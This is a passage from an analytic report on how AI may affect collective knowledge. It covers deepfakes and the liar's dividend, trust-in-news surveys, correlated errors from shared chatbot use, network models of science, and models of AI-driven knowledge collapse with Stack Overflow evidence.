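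Rauch further claims that refuting a falsehood strengthens belief in it by repeating it. The evidence for this is weaker. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that made the false belief stronger. Corrections usually help somewhat, but they don't fully return people to what they would have believed without the falsehood.

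Supporters of the second view can accept this, because they never expected everyone to change their mind. Rauch remarks that many scientists never admit they were wrong, and that younger ones eventually replace them. In the model, this turnover is part of *c*, but it corrects errors slowly. If believers gave up a false theory only by retiring after forty-year careers, *c* would be about 0.025, and with *m* at 0.02, about 44% of the profession would hold the theory in the long run.

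A better reply is that many decisions depend on the record and not on what most people think. Once engineers correct a table of safe loads, the next bridge will be stronger, even though its drivers have never heard of the table. A regulator can withdraw a dangerous drug that half its users still trust. The reply fails where a remedy needs millions of people to act on their own beliefs, as with vaccination or accepting an election result. Persistent false beliefs are most dangerous in those cases, which people who hold the first view usually choose as examples.

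### Corrections that come too late

Mass vaccination in Samoa came too late for the people measles had already killed. A good correction rate may not help in a case like this. In the model, if a scare adds 30 points to the share of believers, 29.5 of those points remain a month later when *c* is 0.18, and 29.7 remain when *c* is 0.09. If all the deaths happen in that month, a society with the higher rate fares almost no better.

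Deutsch concedes that mistakes in surgery or war can kill, but argues that we should make as many of our mistakes as possible in theory or in the laboratory, where the only loss is the theory. Drug trials, fire drills and safety reviews are meant to catch errors before they do harm, and a second nurse reading the label on the vial might have prevented the two deaths that started the scare in Samoa. Popper's advice about rulers has a similar implication. If we expect mistakes, we should limit how much damage any one of them can do.

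This is a good answer for mistakes that people can rehearse for, but it does not cover a new kind of emergency. Deutsch admits that we cannot confine ourselves to theory when the enemy is at the gates. For harms that arrive within days, the first view is right that the false belief itself is the danger, unless an existing institution can respond as quickly as the laboratory in the reservoir town.

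Harari fears that AI will make a fatal mistake that nobody can correct. The Soviet Union concentrated its decisions in one place, where officials could not process all the information and nobody could overrule them. AI can handle far more information than any ministry, so it might appear to solve the first of these problems and tempt governments to centralise again. But it would still be fallible, and Harari expects that such a system would make a terrible mistake sooner or later. The Soviet case only partly supports him. Lysenko's hold on biology lasted for decades and ruined many careers, but it ended in the mid-1960s, and Soviet geneticists got their field back.

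## The case that blanket distrust is the main danger

People who consider blanket distrust the main danger worry more that the public will reject true reports than that it will believe fakes. The philosopher Regina Rini describes an early case in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020). In late 2018 the president of Gabon, Ali Bongo, appeared in a video after a stroke had kept him out of public view for months. Some opponents thought he had died and the army was hiding it with a *deepfake*, a recording fabricated with machine learning. Bongo later reappeared, so the video was probably genuine. His opponents could doubt it because they already knew that deepfakes were possible, and their accusation contributed to a failed coup.

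### Doubt and discernment

People can swing from credulity to generalized distrust without getting any better at telling true claims from false ones. Signal detection theory distinguishes this ability from a person's overall willingness to believe. Suppose that true claims seem more plausible to a listener on average than false ones, though with a lot of overlap, and that the listener accepts every claim whose plausibility is above some cutoff. Raising the cutoff makes the listener reject more false claims, but also more true ones.

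Discernment, written *d′*, is the distance between the average plausibility of true claims and that of false ones, in standard deviations. Bias, written *c*, is how far the cutoff lies above the midpoint between those averages, so a positive *c* means a lean towards doubt. If people accept a share *H* of true claims and a share *F* of false ones, and *z* turns a share into a position on the bell curve, then *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]. The shares in this table are invented:

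| Public | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| After warnings about fakes | 50% | 22% | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| More credulous | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| More discerning | 70% | 22% | 1.30 | 0.12 |

The warnings cut belief in false claims from 30% to 22%, but people became more doubtful of everything, and their ability to tell true claims from false ones hardly changed. A campaign against misinformation might count the drop as a success, and a survey limited to false claims would not show the wider doubt.

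### The arithmetic of rare falsehoods

How much this matters depends on how many of the claims people see are false. Alberto Acerbi, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier (the cognitive scientist who debated van der Linden) used a simple simulation to study this in *Fighting Misinformation or Fighting for Information?* (2022). A simulated public gains a point for accepting a reliable item and loses one for accepting misinformation. They assumed that 5% of the news people see is misinformation, and that people accept 60% of reliable items and 30% of the misinformation.

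Out of 100 items, then, people accept 57 of the 95 true ones and 1.5 of the five false ones. Removing every false item would prevent 1.5 mistaken beliefs. If acceptance of the true items fell by 1.6 percentage points, people would lose about as many correct beliefs (95 × 0.016 = 1.52). Acerbi and colleagues concluded that getting people to accept reliable news is a better use of effort than fighting the small amount of misinformation.

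The warnings in the table look very bad by this measure. For every 100 items, they prevent 0.4 false beliefs but also 9.5 true ones. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the warnings would do more good than harm only if over 56% of the items were false. AI might conceivably push some feeds that far, but 56% is far above 5%.

However, taken literally, the same scoring favours believing everything. The public at the starting point scores 55.5, while somebody who believed every item would score 90. The simulation holds the share of misinformation fixed whatever people do, but liars may be rare partly because people are wary of them. It also sorts items into reliable and false, and the accurate *Chicago Tribune* headline that put so many people off vaccination fits neither category well.

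A more basic objection is that some errors do far more harm than others. Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions* that misinformation can harm individuals and societies. The warnings in the table would be worth it if accepting a false item did more than about 24 times as much damage as missing a true one (9.5 ÷ 0.4). That is easy to imagine if the false item is a fake cancer cure and the missed items are football results.

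The objection applies in both directions, though. A family that ignores a genuine flood warning may drown. The parents in Samoa who accepted that the vaccine was dangerous were also rejecting the true claim that it was safe, and it is hard to say which mistake caused the deaths. The arithmetic does show that anyone who proposes to make the public more suspicious needs to count the true claims people will stop believing, and to say which ones.

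### What warnings do to true claims

In late 2022 a research team tested warnings of this kind on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, and published the results in 2024. Participants saw two mock Facebook posts containing a fact-check, tips for judging the news, or news coverage of misinformation. Each type had a common version and one that the researchers had redesigned to arouse less suspicion. Everyone, including a control group, then rated the accuracy of three true statements and two invented ones on a four-point scale.

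In the United States, most of the warnings made people more sceptical of false statements, as intended. A standard fact-check, which named the politician responsible, lowered ratings of false statements by 0.35 points and of true statements by 0.11. News coverage of the misinformation problem was less selective, lowering ratings of false statements by 0.14 points and of true ones by 0.13. In Poland, four of the six warnings made people more sceptical of true statements, and ordinary news coverage left them less able to tell true from false. In Hong Kong, the effects were not statistically significant.

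The redesigned versions mostly did no better. One fact-check, which focused on the claim and left out who was behind it, looked promising in the United States, where it cut belief in false statements by 0.37 points with no significant effect on belief in true ones. But in Poland the same design raised scepticism of true statements by 0.16 points. Only the fact-checks improved discernment (the ratings of true statements minus those of false ones), and only in the United States.

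If the standard American fact-check affected belief in everything its readers saw afterwards, and 95% of what they saw was true, the lost belief in true items would outweigh the reduced belief in false ones by almost six to one. But when the researchers went back to the American participants a week later, all the effects had disappeared. Most of the warnings had never affected trust in journalists, scientists or the other institutions on the list. One warning seems to produce a few days of caution at most. Nobody has shown whether years of hearing that anything might be fake would have a more lasting effect.

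### The liar's dividend

Doubt is also useful to people with something to hide. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term *liar's dividend* for the benefit a guilty person gets from dismissing real evidence as fake. When Amnesty International published a damning report on Syria, President Bashar al-Assad replied, "You can forge anything these days." Lawyers have tried the same argument in court.

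Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults to test whether politicians benefit from calling real scandals fake. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four retired or inactive politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive. In most of the experiments, the politician either stayed silent or called the story fake. In one version of the denial, the politician stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and in another, the politician blamed political opponents.

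When the scandal was presented as text, the appeal to uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations, and the attack on opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. Supporters of the other party responded as well as supporters of the politician's own.

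The denials failed to raise support in three of four tests when the evidence was video. The exception was in November 2022, when blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8% between the two video experiments, so growing awareness may have made the excuse more believable. But the later experiment also used a different pool of participants and took place just after an election, when people may have been more inclined to support their own side.

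Two of the results fit poorly with the view that the liar's dividend is a product of the AI age. Politicians who claimed a story was misinformation did better than those who apologised, but not significantly better than those who simply denied it, as politicians have always done. The claims also had no effect on trust in the media compared with silence, perhaps because trust was already low. Only 23% to 33% of participants who heard no denial said they trusted the media. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the claims than after an apology, but the apology may have raised trust by confirming that the reporters were right.

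It is less clear whether people believed the denials. Most of the experiments found no effect on belief in the scandal. The last one used a clearer question, and the share of people who thought the politician had really made the remark dropped from 44% to about 35%. Schiff and colleagues found in separate work that a fact-check can eliminate the politician's gain, so the dividend depends partly on whether anyone checks the denial.

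Both video experiments took place before the public had tools that make convincing video from a typed description. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study from Sudan, has more recent material, though it analysed public comments rather than running an experiment. In one case, it looked at replies to a recording that investigators had found to be AI-generated. Commenters generally distrusted the recording, but only 10.3% of the comments mentioned AI, while 37% expressed distrust of the source and 15.1% expressed support for the person in the recording.

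Many of these people were therefore right to reject the recording, but for reasons that would have led them to reject a genuine one, which is still a failure to track the truth. People also doubted what came from the other side, and some who believed the recording explained it away to suit their politics, so this was not really blanket distrust. If this is typical, AI may give people more excuses to believe what they already prefer, and a survey of general trust would be a poor way to detect this.

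### Do recordings keep people honest?

Rini thinks doubt about recordings would do the most harm through its effect on speakers rather than listeners. We learn most of what we know from what others tell us, and recordings help keep them honest, sometimes by exposing a lie directly. Richard Nixon resigned within weeks of handing over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the Watergate investigation. In 2018 a senior Japanese finance official, Junichi Fukuda, denied sexually harassing a reporter and had to resign after she released a recording.

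More often no recording appears, but witnesses are careful because one might. Rini considers this the more important effect. If anyone can dismiss a recording as a deepfake, people have less reason to be truthful about public events. Rini expects the damage to come through a series of public disputes in which experts argue for weeks over whether a recording is real and opinion divides along party lines. These disputes would do harm even if everyone eventually reached the right answer.

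One objection is that testimony has survived even though people have long known that photographs can mislead. Rini answers that moving recordings affect us more strongly than still pictures do. Forgers with machine learning can also respond quickly when a recording is challenged. At present, a second recording from another angle is strong evidence that the first is real, but a forger with good enough software could fake the second one too.

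Rini holds that watching a video is a bit like seeing the event for oneself, and that deepfakes would reduce it to one more person's word. Habgood-Coote (2023) disagrees in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, arguing that we have never relied on the recording alone. We rely on a community of photographers, editors and publishers who follow rules and punish people who break them. Deepfakes make that practice somewhat less reliable, but misleading edits and old footage with false captions had already done so.

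The history supports Habgood-Coote's view. In 1871 the photographer Eugène Appert sold fake photographs of atrocities by the Paris Commune, which he had made by pasting the heads of Communards onto pictures of actors. Film-makers used toy boats to show naval battles in the Spanish-American War of 1898. In 1869, after the trial of a man who sold photographs of ghosts, the *New York World* had already asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" Newspapers went on altering pictures for decades. Trust improved without help from detection technology, when journalists came to define themselves by their commitment to facts and made "faker" an insult.

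Some of Habgood-Coote's reassurance is out of date. The crude 2022 deepfakes of Volodymyr Zelensky and Vladimir Putin, with badly attached heads and flickering teeth, are poor evidence of what forgers can do now. The main argument still applies when fakes are convincing, but it depends on somebody being able to enforce the rules. An editor could sack a photographer who faked a picture. An anonymous account is much harder to punish, and the newspapers that enforced the rules have less control over what people see. The history suggests that trust in recordings can recover from widespread fakery, but the recovery took roughly half a century and required a working profession.

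The experiments on the liar's dividend are the nearest thing to a test of Rini's prediction. In 2021 and 2022, people could still mostly use video to hold politicians to account, which is evidence against an early collapse. It is much weaker evidence about 2026, and the studies did not measure whether witnesses have become more careless.

### How much people trust the news

The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), based on an online survey of 97,520 people in 48 markets, gives some support to the claim that distrust is spreading. After three years at 40%, the share of people who trust most news most of the time fell to 37%, the lowest since the survey began asking in 2015. It fell in 29 markets, and according to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*, the steepest drops were in the Philippines, Ireland, Thailand and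 Peru. In the United States it was 25% overall and 15% among people on the political right. The survey also found that 62% of respondents worried about what is real and what is fake online, up four points in a year.

But people still tell sources apart. Trust in the most widely used news brands held up better than trust in news overall, and in the five countries where overall trust fell most, no individual brand lost nearly as much. Only 22% trust news on social media and 20% trust answers from AI chatbots. Since people are getting more of their news from these places, overall trust could fall even if nobody changed their opinion of any source.

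This shift probably explains only part of the fall. The share of people whose main source of news is social media or video networks rose from 22% to 30% in five years. Even if half of those who moved used to trust their news and only 22% do now, that would lower overall trust by about two points in five years, and it fell three points in one year. The Reuters Institute puts more weight on politics, including unstable governments, divisive elections and politicians' attacks on journalists.

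These surveys also measure journalism's reputation, which can differ from its quality. In the Columbia Journalism Review's *The Trust Trap*, Emily Bell calls trust one of the least reliable measures of journalism's quality, because it falls when populist governments deride an outlet, however good its reporting is. Trust can also rise for reasons that have little to do with quality. Gallup's American figure recovered slightly to 33% in 2026, mostly because Republicans had a little more faith in their own news sources. This doesn't settle whether such figures can still serve as a warning sign.

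### When distrust is deserved

Low trust is reasonable when the source is bad. Serbia and Slovakia are among the five markets where people trust the news least, and people there are also among the most likely to think that politicians, media owners and organised crime influence it. If they are right, persuading them to trust the news more would make them worse informed. Habgood-Coote thinks that distrust of media and political institutions is partly justified, and that talk of deepfakes draws attention away from reforming those institutions. One of his examples of unreliable recording is photographic film, which manufacturers calibrated for white skin until the 1980s. As a result, ordinary, unforged photographs misrepresented people with darker skin and often hid their faces in shadow.

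We can borrow Nozick's conditions to tell healthy distrust from harmful distrust. Someone's distrust of a newspaper is healthy if they would trust it more when its reporting improved and less when it got worse. It is harmful if nothing the newspaper did could change it. Surveys that measure only how much people trust the news cannot distinguish the two.

The distinction also affects whether distrust counts as damage to beliefs or to institutions. Distrust is a belief about whether a source is reliable, but it can also prevent errors from being corrected. If residents ignore a laboratory's accurate results, those results can't correct their mistakes, however well the laboratory works.

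In the simple model from the previous section, distrust reduces both the rate at which people adopt a false belief and the rate at which they drop it. If both rates change in proportion to the shares in the table of warnings, adoption falls from 2% to about 1.5% a year and correction from 18% to 15%. The long-run share of believers then falls slightly, from 10% to 8.9%, but a scare takes 4.2 years to fade by half instead of 3.5. For a single lasting falsehood, moderate distrust might therefore do some good. The case against distrust is strongest when people need to accept something new and true quickly, or if Rini is right that officials and witnesses will lie more once nobody can catch them.

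The remedy depends on whether the distrust is deserved. If a laboratory is competent but nobody believes it, better equipment will help little. Letting residents watch the tests, or asking a rival to repeat them, might help more. If a laboratory has been careless, a campaign to restore confidence in it would leave people trusting bad results.

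## Can individuals become better informed while society becomes worse at finding truth?

Goldman judges a practice by the average accuracy of individual beliefs. But societies also reach conclusions together, through votes, juries and scientific consensus. A change that makes every member more accurate can still make the joint conclusion less accurate.

Suppose 101 people vote on whether a dam is safe. Each is right 60% of the time, and they err independently, so one person's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. The majority is then right about 98% of the time. It is wrong only when at least 51 people are wrong, and on average about 40 are.

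Now suppose that all 101 people ask the same chatbot, which is right 90% of the time, and vote as it advises. Each person's accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, but the majority's falls from 98% to 90%. Goldman's average would rise sharply, even though a wrong verdict has become about five times as likely. The reverse is also possible. If 1,001 people vote independently and each is right 55% of the time, they are individually less accurate than the original 101, but their majority is right about 99.9% of the time.

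Individuals can become better informed while society becomes worse at finding truth if their *errors become more correlated*, meaning that more people make the same mistakes because they rely on the same source. Voting tends to cancel out independent mistakes but can't cancel out shared ones. Even a weak correlation makes a large group's average much less informative. If *n* people's errors have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is only as informative as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent people. When *ρ* is 0.1, the average of 101 people is only as informative as that of about nine independent people, and adding more people can never raise that number above ten.

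The vote becomes less accurate even if only some people copy the chatbot. If 21 of the 101 follow it and the other 80 judge for themselves, the majority is right about 93% of the time. With 41 followers, it is right about 90% of the time, the same as if everyone had copied.

The example has limits. A person choosing a cream for a rash doesn't need a vote and is better off with the 90% source. A chatbot that was right 99% of the time would be more accurate than the independent majority. But when a majority of independent voters is wrong, dozens of others have usually voted against it, and any of them might demand a second inspection. If everyone copies one source, a wrong verdict is unanimous and there may be nobody to question it.

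People can also end up sharing an error by sensibly listening to one another. Kevin Zollman's *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025) describes a game in which a bag holds mostly red or mostly blue marbles. Players take turns drawing three in private and announcing a guess, which all later players hear. Suppose the first player draws two red and one blue, and says red. The second draws two blue and one red, but knows that the first saw at least two reds, so red is still the better guess. The third and fourth make the same draw as the second and also say red. Together, the players have drawn seven blue marbles and five red ones, yet all four said red. Economists call this an *information cascade*. Each player does better by listening, but the group wastes most of the evidence its members have seen.

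Groups in laboratory versions of the game waste information in much the same way. Some players ignore the others and announce their own draw, which helps everyone after them.

### Good methods for one scientist and for many

In *The Independence Thesis*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011) argue that rational individuals can form irrational groups and that irrational individuals can form rational ones. If so, rules for good individual reasoning do not determine how a scientific community should work, nor do rules for a good community determine how its members should reason.

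In their model, scientists repeatedly choose which theory to work on. How useful each result is depends partly on luck, and scientists see their own results and those of their neighbours in a network. A *method* is a rule for choosing the next theory based on the results so far. It succeeds if the probability of working on the best theory approaches 100% over time. A method can therefore fail even if it reveals which theory is best. For example, a physicist who rotated through every theory forever would learn which was best but would still spend time on Aristotle's.

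Mayo-Wilson and colleagues distinguish four criteria:

| Criterion | What must succeed | Under what conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Convergent in isolation | One method | The scientist works alone |
| Convergent in an isolated group | A set of methods | Everyone in the network uses a method from the set |
| Universally convergent | One method | Any network, whatever methods the others use |
| Group universally convergent | A set of methods | Any network in which the set's users are linked through one another |

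A method can provably work in isolation and fail when a whole group adopts it. Imagine a scientist who usually works on the most successful theory so far, but at round *n* picks one at random with probability 1/*n*ᵏ, where *k* is the number of experiments she has seen divided by the number she has done herself. She therefore explores less when colleagues supply more evidence, which seems reasonable. If she works alone, *k* is 1. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, she never stops trying alternatives and eventually finds the best theory. If she and one colleague see each other's work, *k* is 2. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so each of them makes fewer than two random choices in total, on average. If those go badly, both may permanently abandon the best theory.

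A group can also succeed with methods that would fail for a scientist working alone. Suppose each scientist has a favourite theory, tries it at round *n* with probability 1/*n*, and otherwise follows the best results so far. Alone, she might never test a theory better than her favourite. But if every theory is someone's favourite, someone keeps testing the best one, and the others gradually learn from the results.

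The thesis is only half true under the two universal criteria. If each method in a set succeeds in every network, the set also succeeds as a group. But a set can meet the group criterion even when none of its methods meets the individual one, as the scientists with favourites show.

These proofs establish what happens eventually, but not how soon, so a community that is certain to find the right treatment may still take centuries to find it.

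### When sharing less helps

Simulations can take less time to show what happens. In an early simulation, Zollman found that a community of scientists is sometimes more reliable when its members know less about their colleagues' results.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the result with an example about doctors. An old drug works for 50% of patients. A new one works for 50.1%, but the doctors know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each doctor starts with a random level of confidence in the new drug, prescribes whichever drug seems better, and updates on her own results and those of her contacts. Only doctors who prescribe the new drug produce evidence about it. If unlucky results persuade all of them to go back to the old one, they get no further evidence about the new drug and never correct the mistake.

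When all doctors share their results, one unlucky batch of patients can lead the whole community to abandon a new drug that is actually better. If each doctor hears from only two others, bad results spread slowly, and someone is more likely to keep prescribing the drug long enough to get more representative results. In Jonathan Weisberg's replication with ten simulated researchers, the community settled on the better option in 97% of runs when the researchers were connected in a ring, and in 89% when everyone shared with everyone.

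Rosenstock and colleagues then reran the model at least 10,000 times for each of many settings, and in a 2016 preprint they called decreasing connectivity "a robustly poor recommendation". Sharing less helped only when there were few researchers, they collected little data at a time, and the two options were almost equally good. Zollman's original problem was hard because telling a 50.1% success rate from a 49.9% one by two standard errors takes about 250,000 patients, whereas telling 55% from 45% takes about 100. On easier problems, cutting connections only slowed everyone down.

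Zollman's result is therefore a weak argument for withholding information from scientists. It better supports making sure that someone keeps testing an option after most people have given up on it, which a funder could arrange with larger trials. A chatbot that gave every doctor the same summary of early results would resemble full sharing, but these findings suggest that this would mainly be a worry in small fields with scarce data, such as rare diseases.

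### One aggregator or many

An AI system that answers everyone's questions also learns from what people write, including what they wrote after consulting it. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models this loop. In the model, each person starts with a noisy estimate of some quantity, then repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of the estimates of the people they listen to, until everyone agrees. The *learning gap* is the distance between this consensus and the plain average of the starting estimates, which gives everyone's information equal weight.

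Even without AI, a majority can have more influence on a consensus than its share of the population. If a majority group twice the size of a minority mixes freely with it, the majority has two-thirds of the influence on the final consensus, equal to its share of the population. The model's equations imply that if people are five times as likely to be linked to their own group as to the other, the majority's influence rises to about 76%. With near-total separation it approaches 80%, because members of the majority keep hearing their own views repeated.

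The AI averages people's current estimates, giving each group some weight, and blends the result with its own previous output. People then mix its answer into their beliefs, which become its next training data. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues asked whether any choice of weights would make learning better than it would be without AI, across a range of plausible patterns of segregation and AI use. A range of weights will if the AI updates slowly enough, but practically none will if it updates too quickly, because it keeps relearning the distortions it has just spread. In the two-to-one example, an AI that gives the majority more than 80% of the weight always makes learning worse. Giving the minority extra weight helps only when segregation is moderate.

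They then compared this global system with local ones. Each group has first-hand knowledge of one topic, and each topic has an aggregator that learns only from the group that knows about it, much as a local newspaper might. Local aggregators improve learning on every topic compared with having none. Replacing them with a single global aggregator makes learning worse on at least one topic, because no single set of weights can give the knowledgeable group more influence on both.

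This result depends a good deal on the model's assumptions. The local aggregators learn only from informed people, and those people rely on them more than outsiders do. A local aggregator that learned from uninformed people, such as a local paper that printed its readers' guesses about foreign wars, would do less well. The global aggregator is at a disadvantage because it uses the same weights for every topic, so the theorem is more about uniform weighting than about size. A large AI system that gave nurses more weight on nursing and farmers more weight on soil would be closer to a collection of local aggregators, even if one company ran it.

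### How knowledge could collapse

The people in that model never seek out new information. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) examines whether people who have to find new information themselves will keep making the effort once AI gives them good advice.

Each person needs two kinds of knowledge. *General knowledge*, such as how diseases work, is useful to everyone, while *personal knowledge*, such as one patient's symptoms, is useful in a single case. The same effort produces both. A doctor who puzzles over a difficult case learns about the patient and also adds a little to medical knowledge. She benefits from what she learns about the patient, but the benefit of adding to medical knowledge goes almost entirely to other people, so it gives her no reason to work harder.

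The model measures knowledge by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of the remaining uncertainty. General knowledge, *X*, changes from one period to the next according to

1/*X*(*t*+1) = 1/(*X*(*t*) + *λIe*(*t*)) + Σ²

Here *e* is each person's effort, *I* is the size of the community that pools its findings, and *λ* is how much general knowledge a unit of effort produces. Σ² is how much the world changes in each period. Changes such as new diseases or financial products make old knowledge less useful.

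Suppose Σ² = 0.25 and *X* = 2. If the community's effort adds 2, precision rises to 4 and the variance falls to 0.25. Change in the world then adds 0.25 to the variance, which brings it to 0.5 and returns *X* to 2. The community therefore has to add 2 every period to keep *X* at 2. If it added only 1, *X* would gradually fall to about 1.56. If it added nothing, *X* would halve in two periods and keep falling towards zero.

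In the model, AI advises people about their own cases. The precision of a person's estimate about her case, *Y*, is the sum of what she already knew, what her effort adds and what the AI adds. She succeeds if her estimate is within one unit of the truth. Without AI, effort that raises *Y* from 1 to 2 raises her probability of success from 68% to 84%. If the AI has already added 3, the same effort raises *Y* from 4 to 5 and the probability from 95% to 97%. Her effort is now worth about an eighth as much to her, so she makes less of it. She is right to do so, because she gets a better result with less work. But she also adds less to the general knowledge available to people who come later.

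The value of personal knowledge also depends on general knowledge, because a list of symptoms is of little use to someone who does not understand the disease. As general knowledge (*X*) falls, effort becomes even less rewarding, and this feedback makes a collapse possible.

Whether it happens depends partly on how steeply the cost of effort rises. Effort *e* costs *e*^α/α, and people cut back more sharply in response to a lower reward when α is smaller. When *X* is close to zero, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to *X*², while the effort people choose is proportional to *X*^(1/(2(α − 1))). The chosen effort shrinks faster than the required effort if the second exponent is greater than 2, which happens when α is below 5/4.

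For example, if *X* is tiny and falls by another factor of ten, the effort required falls to a hundredth. If α is 1.5, people's actual effort falls to a tenth, which is more than enough, and knowledge recovers. If α is 1.2, their effort falls to about a three-hundredth, which is too little, and knowledge keeps shrinking to zero.

When α − 1 is below 1/4 and AI is not too accurate, a society has two stable states, one with zero knowledge and one with plenty. A society above the threshold between them stays knowledgeable. More accurate AI raises the threshold and lowers the high-knowledge state until, at a critical accuracy, the two meet and disappear. Beyond that accuracy, every society ends at zero, even with excellent personal advice, because nobody understands enough to use it. When α − 1 is above 1/4, societies do not collapse to zero in this way, but more accurate AI still reduces general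 knowledge, and beyond some point the loss outweighs the benefit of better advice.

Acemoglu and colleagues consider two remedies. The first is for a regulator to make AI advice less accurate. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from MIT, describes this as a temporary moratorium to rebuild knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on accuracy. This remedy works only if the society starts with enough knowledge to recover once the AI is off. The second is to pool human findings better, through forums, repositories and professional networks. In the model, better pooling always helps, but with diminishing returns, because for large communities the AI accuracy that triggers collapse rises only with the logarithm of *I*.

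The cap would be hard to impose. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that no developer has a reason to make its own product worse, and that countries would struggle to verify one another's compliance. They think individual professions could restrict AI advice more easily, but they prefer better pooling, which a country can pursue alone.

### What the collapse depends on

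In the model, knowledge collapses completely only if personal knowledge is worthless without general knowledge, which seems too strong an assumption. A patient who takes the right pill gets better without knowing any pharmacology. If personal knowledge had even a little value by itself, the model's equations imply that people would still make some effort when *X* was zero. That effort would produce some general knowledge, so *X* would not stay at zero. Society could still get stuck with much less knowledge than before, which might be a serious harm in itself.

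The baseline model also assumes that AI adds no general knowledge, but AI systems proved major new theorems in 2026. Acemoglu and colleagues anticipated such exceptions, and they name formal proof checking, games and algorithm search as areas where AI can produce something new because a machine can verify the result. In an extension on *synthetic data*, which AI generates without human effort, they add a fixed amount to general knowledge in every period, and the zero state disappears. In the numerical example above, an AI contribution of 0.5 per period would hold *X* at about 1.19 even if people did nothing, and a contribution of 2 would replace human effort entirely.

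More accurate personal advice still lowers general knowledge in this extension, but only because the AI's rate of discovery stays fixed while its advice improves. In practice, the same advances may improve both. Kallel and El Louadi let the AI's contribution grow with its accuracy, and general knowledge can then rise. They also suggest that AI could help people contribute more for the same effort, for example by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report. Acemoglu and colleagues consider AI that also pools human findings more effectively as it improves. They find that general knowledge still vanishes at very high accuracy unless pooling improves fast enough.

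The mathematical results therefore refute the assumption for mathematics, and probably for other fields where a machine can easily check an answer. They are weaker evidence on questions such as whether a flood defence will hold or why a school is failing. Checking those answers is slow and requires people on site, and the model predicts that those people will stop trying.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Hollis Robbins objects that the model leaves out an important group, the people whose main work is to maintain and pass on what others need to know. Everyone in the model learns for private gain and contributes to general knowledge by accident. Anthropologists have found that about a third of adult women in every population studied are past childbearing age and still economically productive, and Robbins thinks their modern equivalents include senior practitioners in medicine, law and engineering.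 AI advice doesn't remove these people's reason to work, because they weren't working for the private reward. In the model's mathematics, they remove the zero state, as synthetic data does.

This is the most useful of the criticisms because Robbins adds something close to what this report calls an epistemic institution: textbook editors, reviewers and teachers who are paid to maintain general knowledge. In the model, only amateurs maintain it, so the model is a poor forecast for a society with working institutions and a better guide to what might happen if those institutions failed. But Robbins's answer assumes that someone keeps paying the professionals. The economist Thiemo Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, doubts that markets will, because they reward private predictions and underpay for validation and replication.

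The model's most important number is how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls, and nobody has measured it. If α − 1 is below 1/4, a 10% fall in the reward reduces effort by more than a third. That looks extreme for doctors or engineers, who have licences and reputations to protect, though perhaps not for somebody fixing a spreadsheet. In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) discuss evidence that handing mental work to AI can keep people from learning skills and weaken the ones they have, but they stress that the risk depends on how people use AI. General knowledge could also grow if people spend the time AI saves them on harder problems and publish what they find. Kallel and El Louadi cite studies in which AI helped customer-support staff and professional writers work faster.

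### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

The best evidence for the model's central mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask and answer questions in public. A programmer who fixes a rare bug benefits mostly from having working code. Writing up the solution mainly helps strangers who hit the same bug later, so the site depends on the kind of contribution that should dwindle if the model is right.

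ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022. Kallel and El Louadi report that Maria del Rio-Chanona and two colleagues found that the number of questions on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter over the next six months, relative to similar sites and to regions with restricted access to ChatGPT. A general slump in programming is therefore unlikely to explain the drop. The decline continued afterwards. The Stone Center considers this decline and falling activity on Wikipedia suggestive evidence that AI has already made it harder to build shared knowledge.

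It is good evidence that people ask fewer public questions when they can ask a machine privately. It doesn't show that programmers know less, or that the answers already on the site have become less reliable. It also doesn't show how much ChatGPT reduced the reward for asking, which nobody knows. Kallel and El Louadi also warn that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis, where researchers cannot count it.

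Even if questions have only moved from public forums to private chats, some chances to correct errors may be lost. On a forum, a stranger can point out a wrong answer, and later readers benefit. In a private chat, the only person who sees the answer is the one who asked, and she may not know enough to notice that it's wrong.

Kallel and El Louadi predict that if AI depends on the knowledge people share, its advice should eventually get worse in fields where they have stopped sharing. This prediction is absent from Acemoglu and colleagues' equations, which hold the AI's accuracy fixed. Programming would be a natural place to look for such a decline, but AI systems have become far better at writing code since 2022. However, AI developers have had a substitute for the missing human answers, because a computer can run a program to see whether it works. A fairer test would be a field in which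 people have stopped sharing knowledge and no machine can check the result.

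## How much people are misinformed, and how much AI changes their minds

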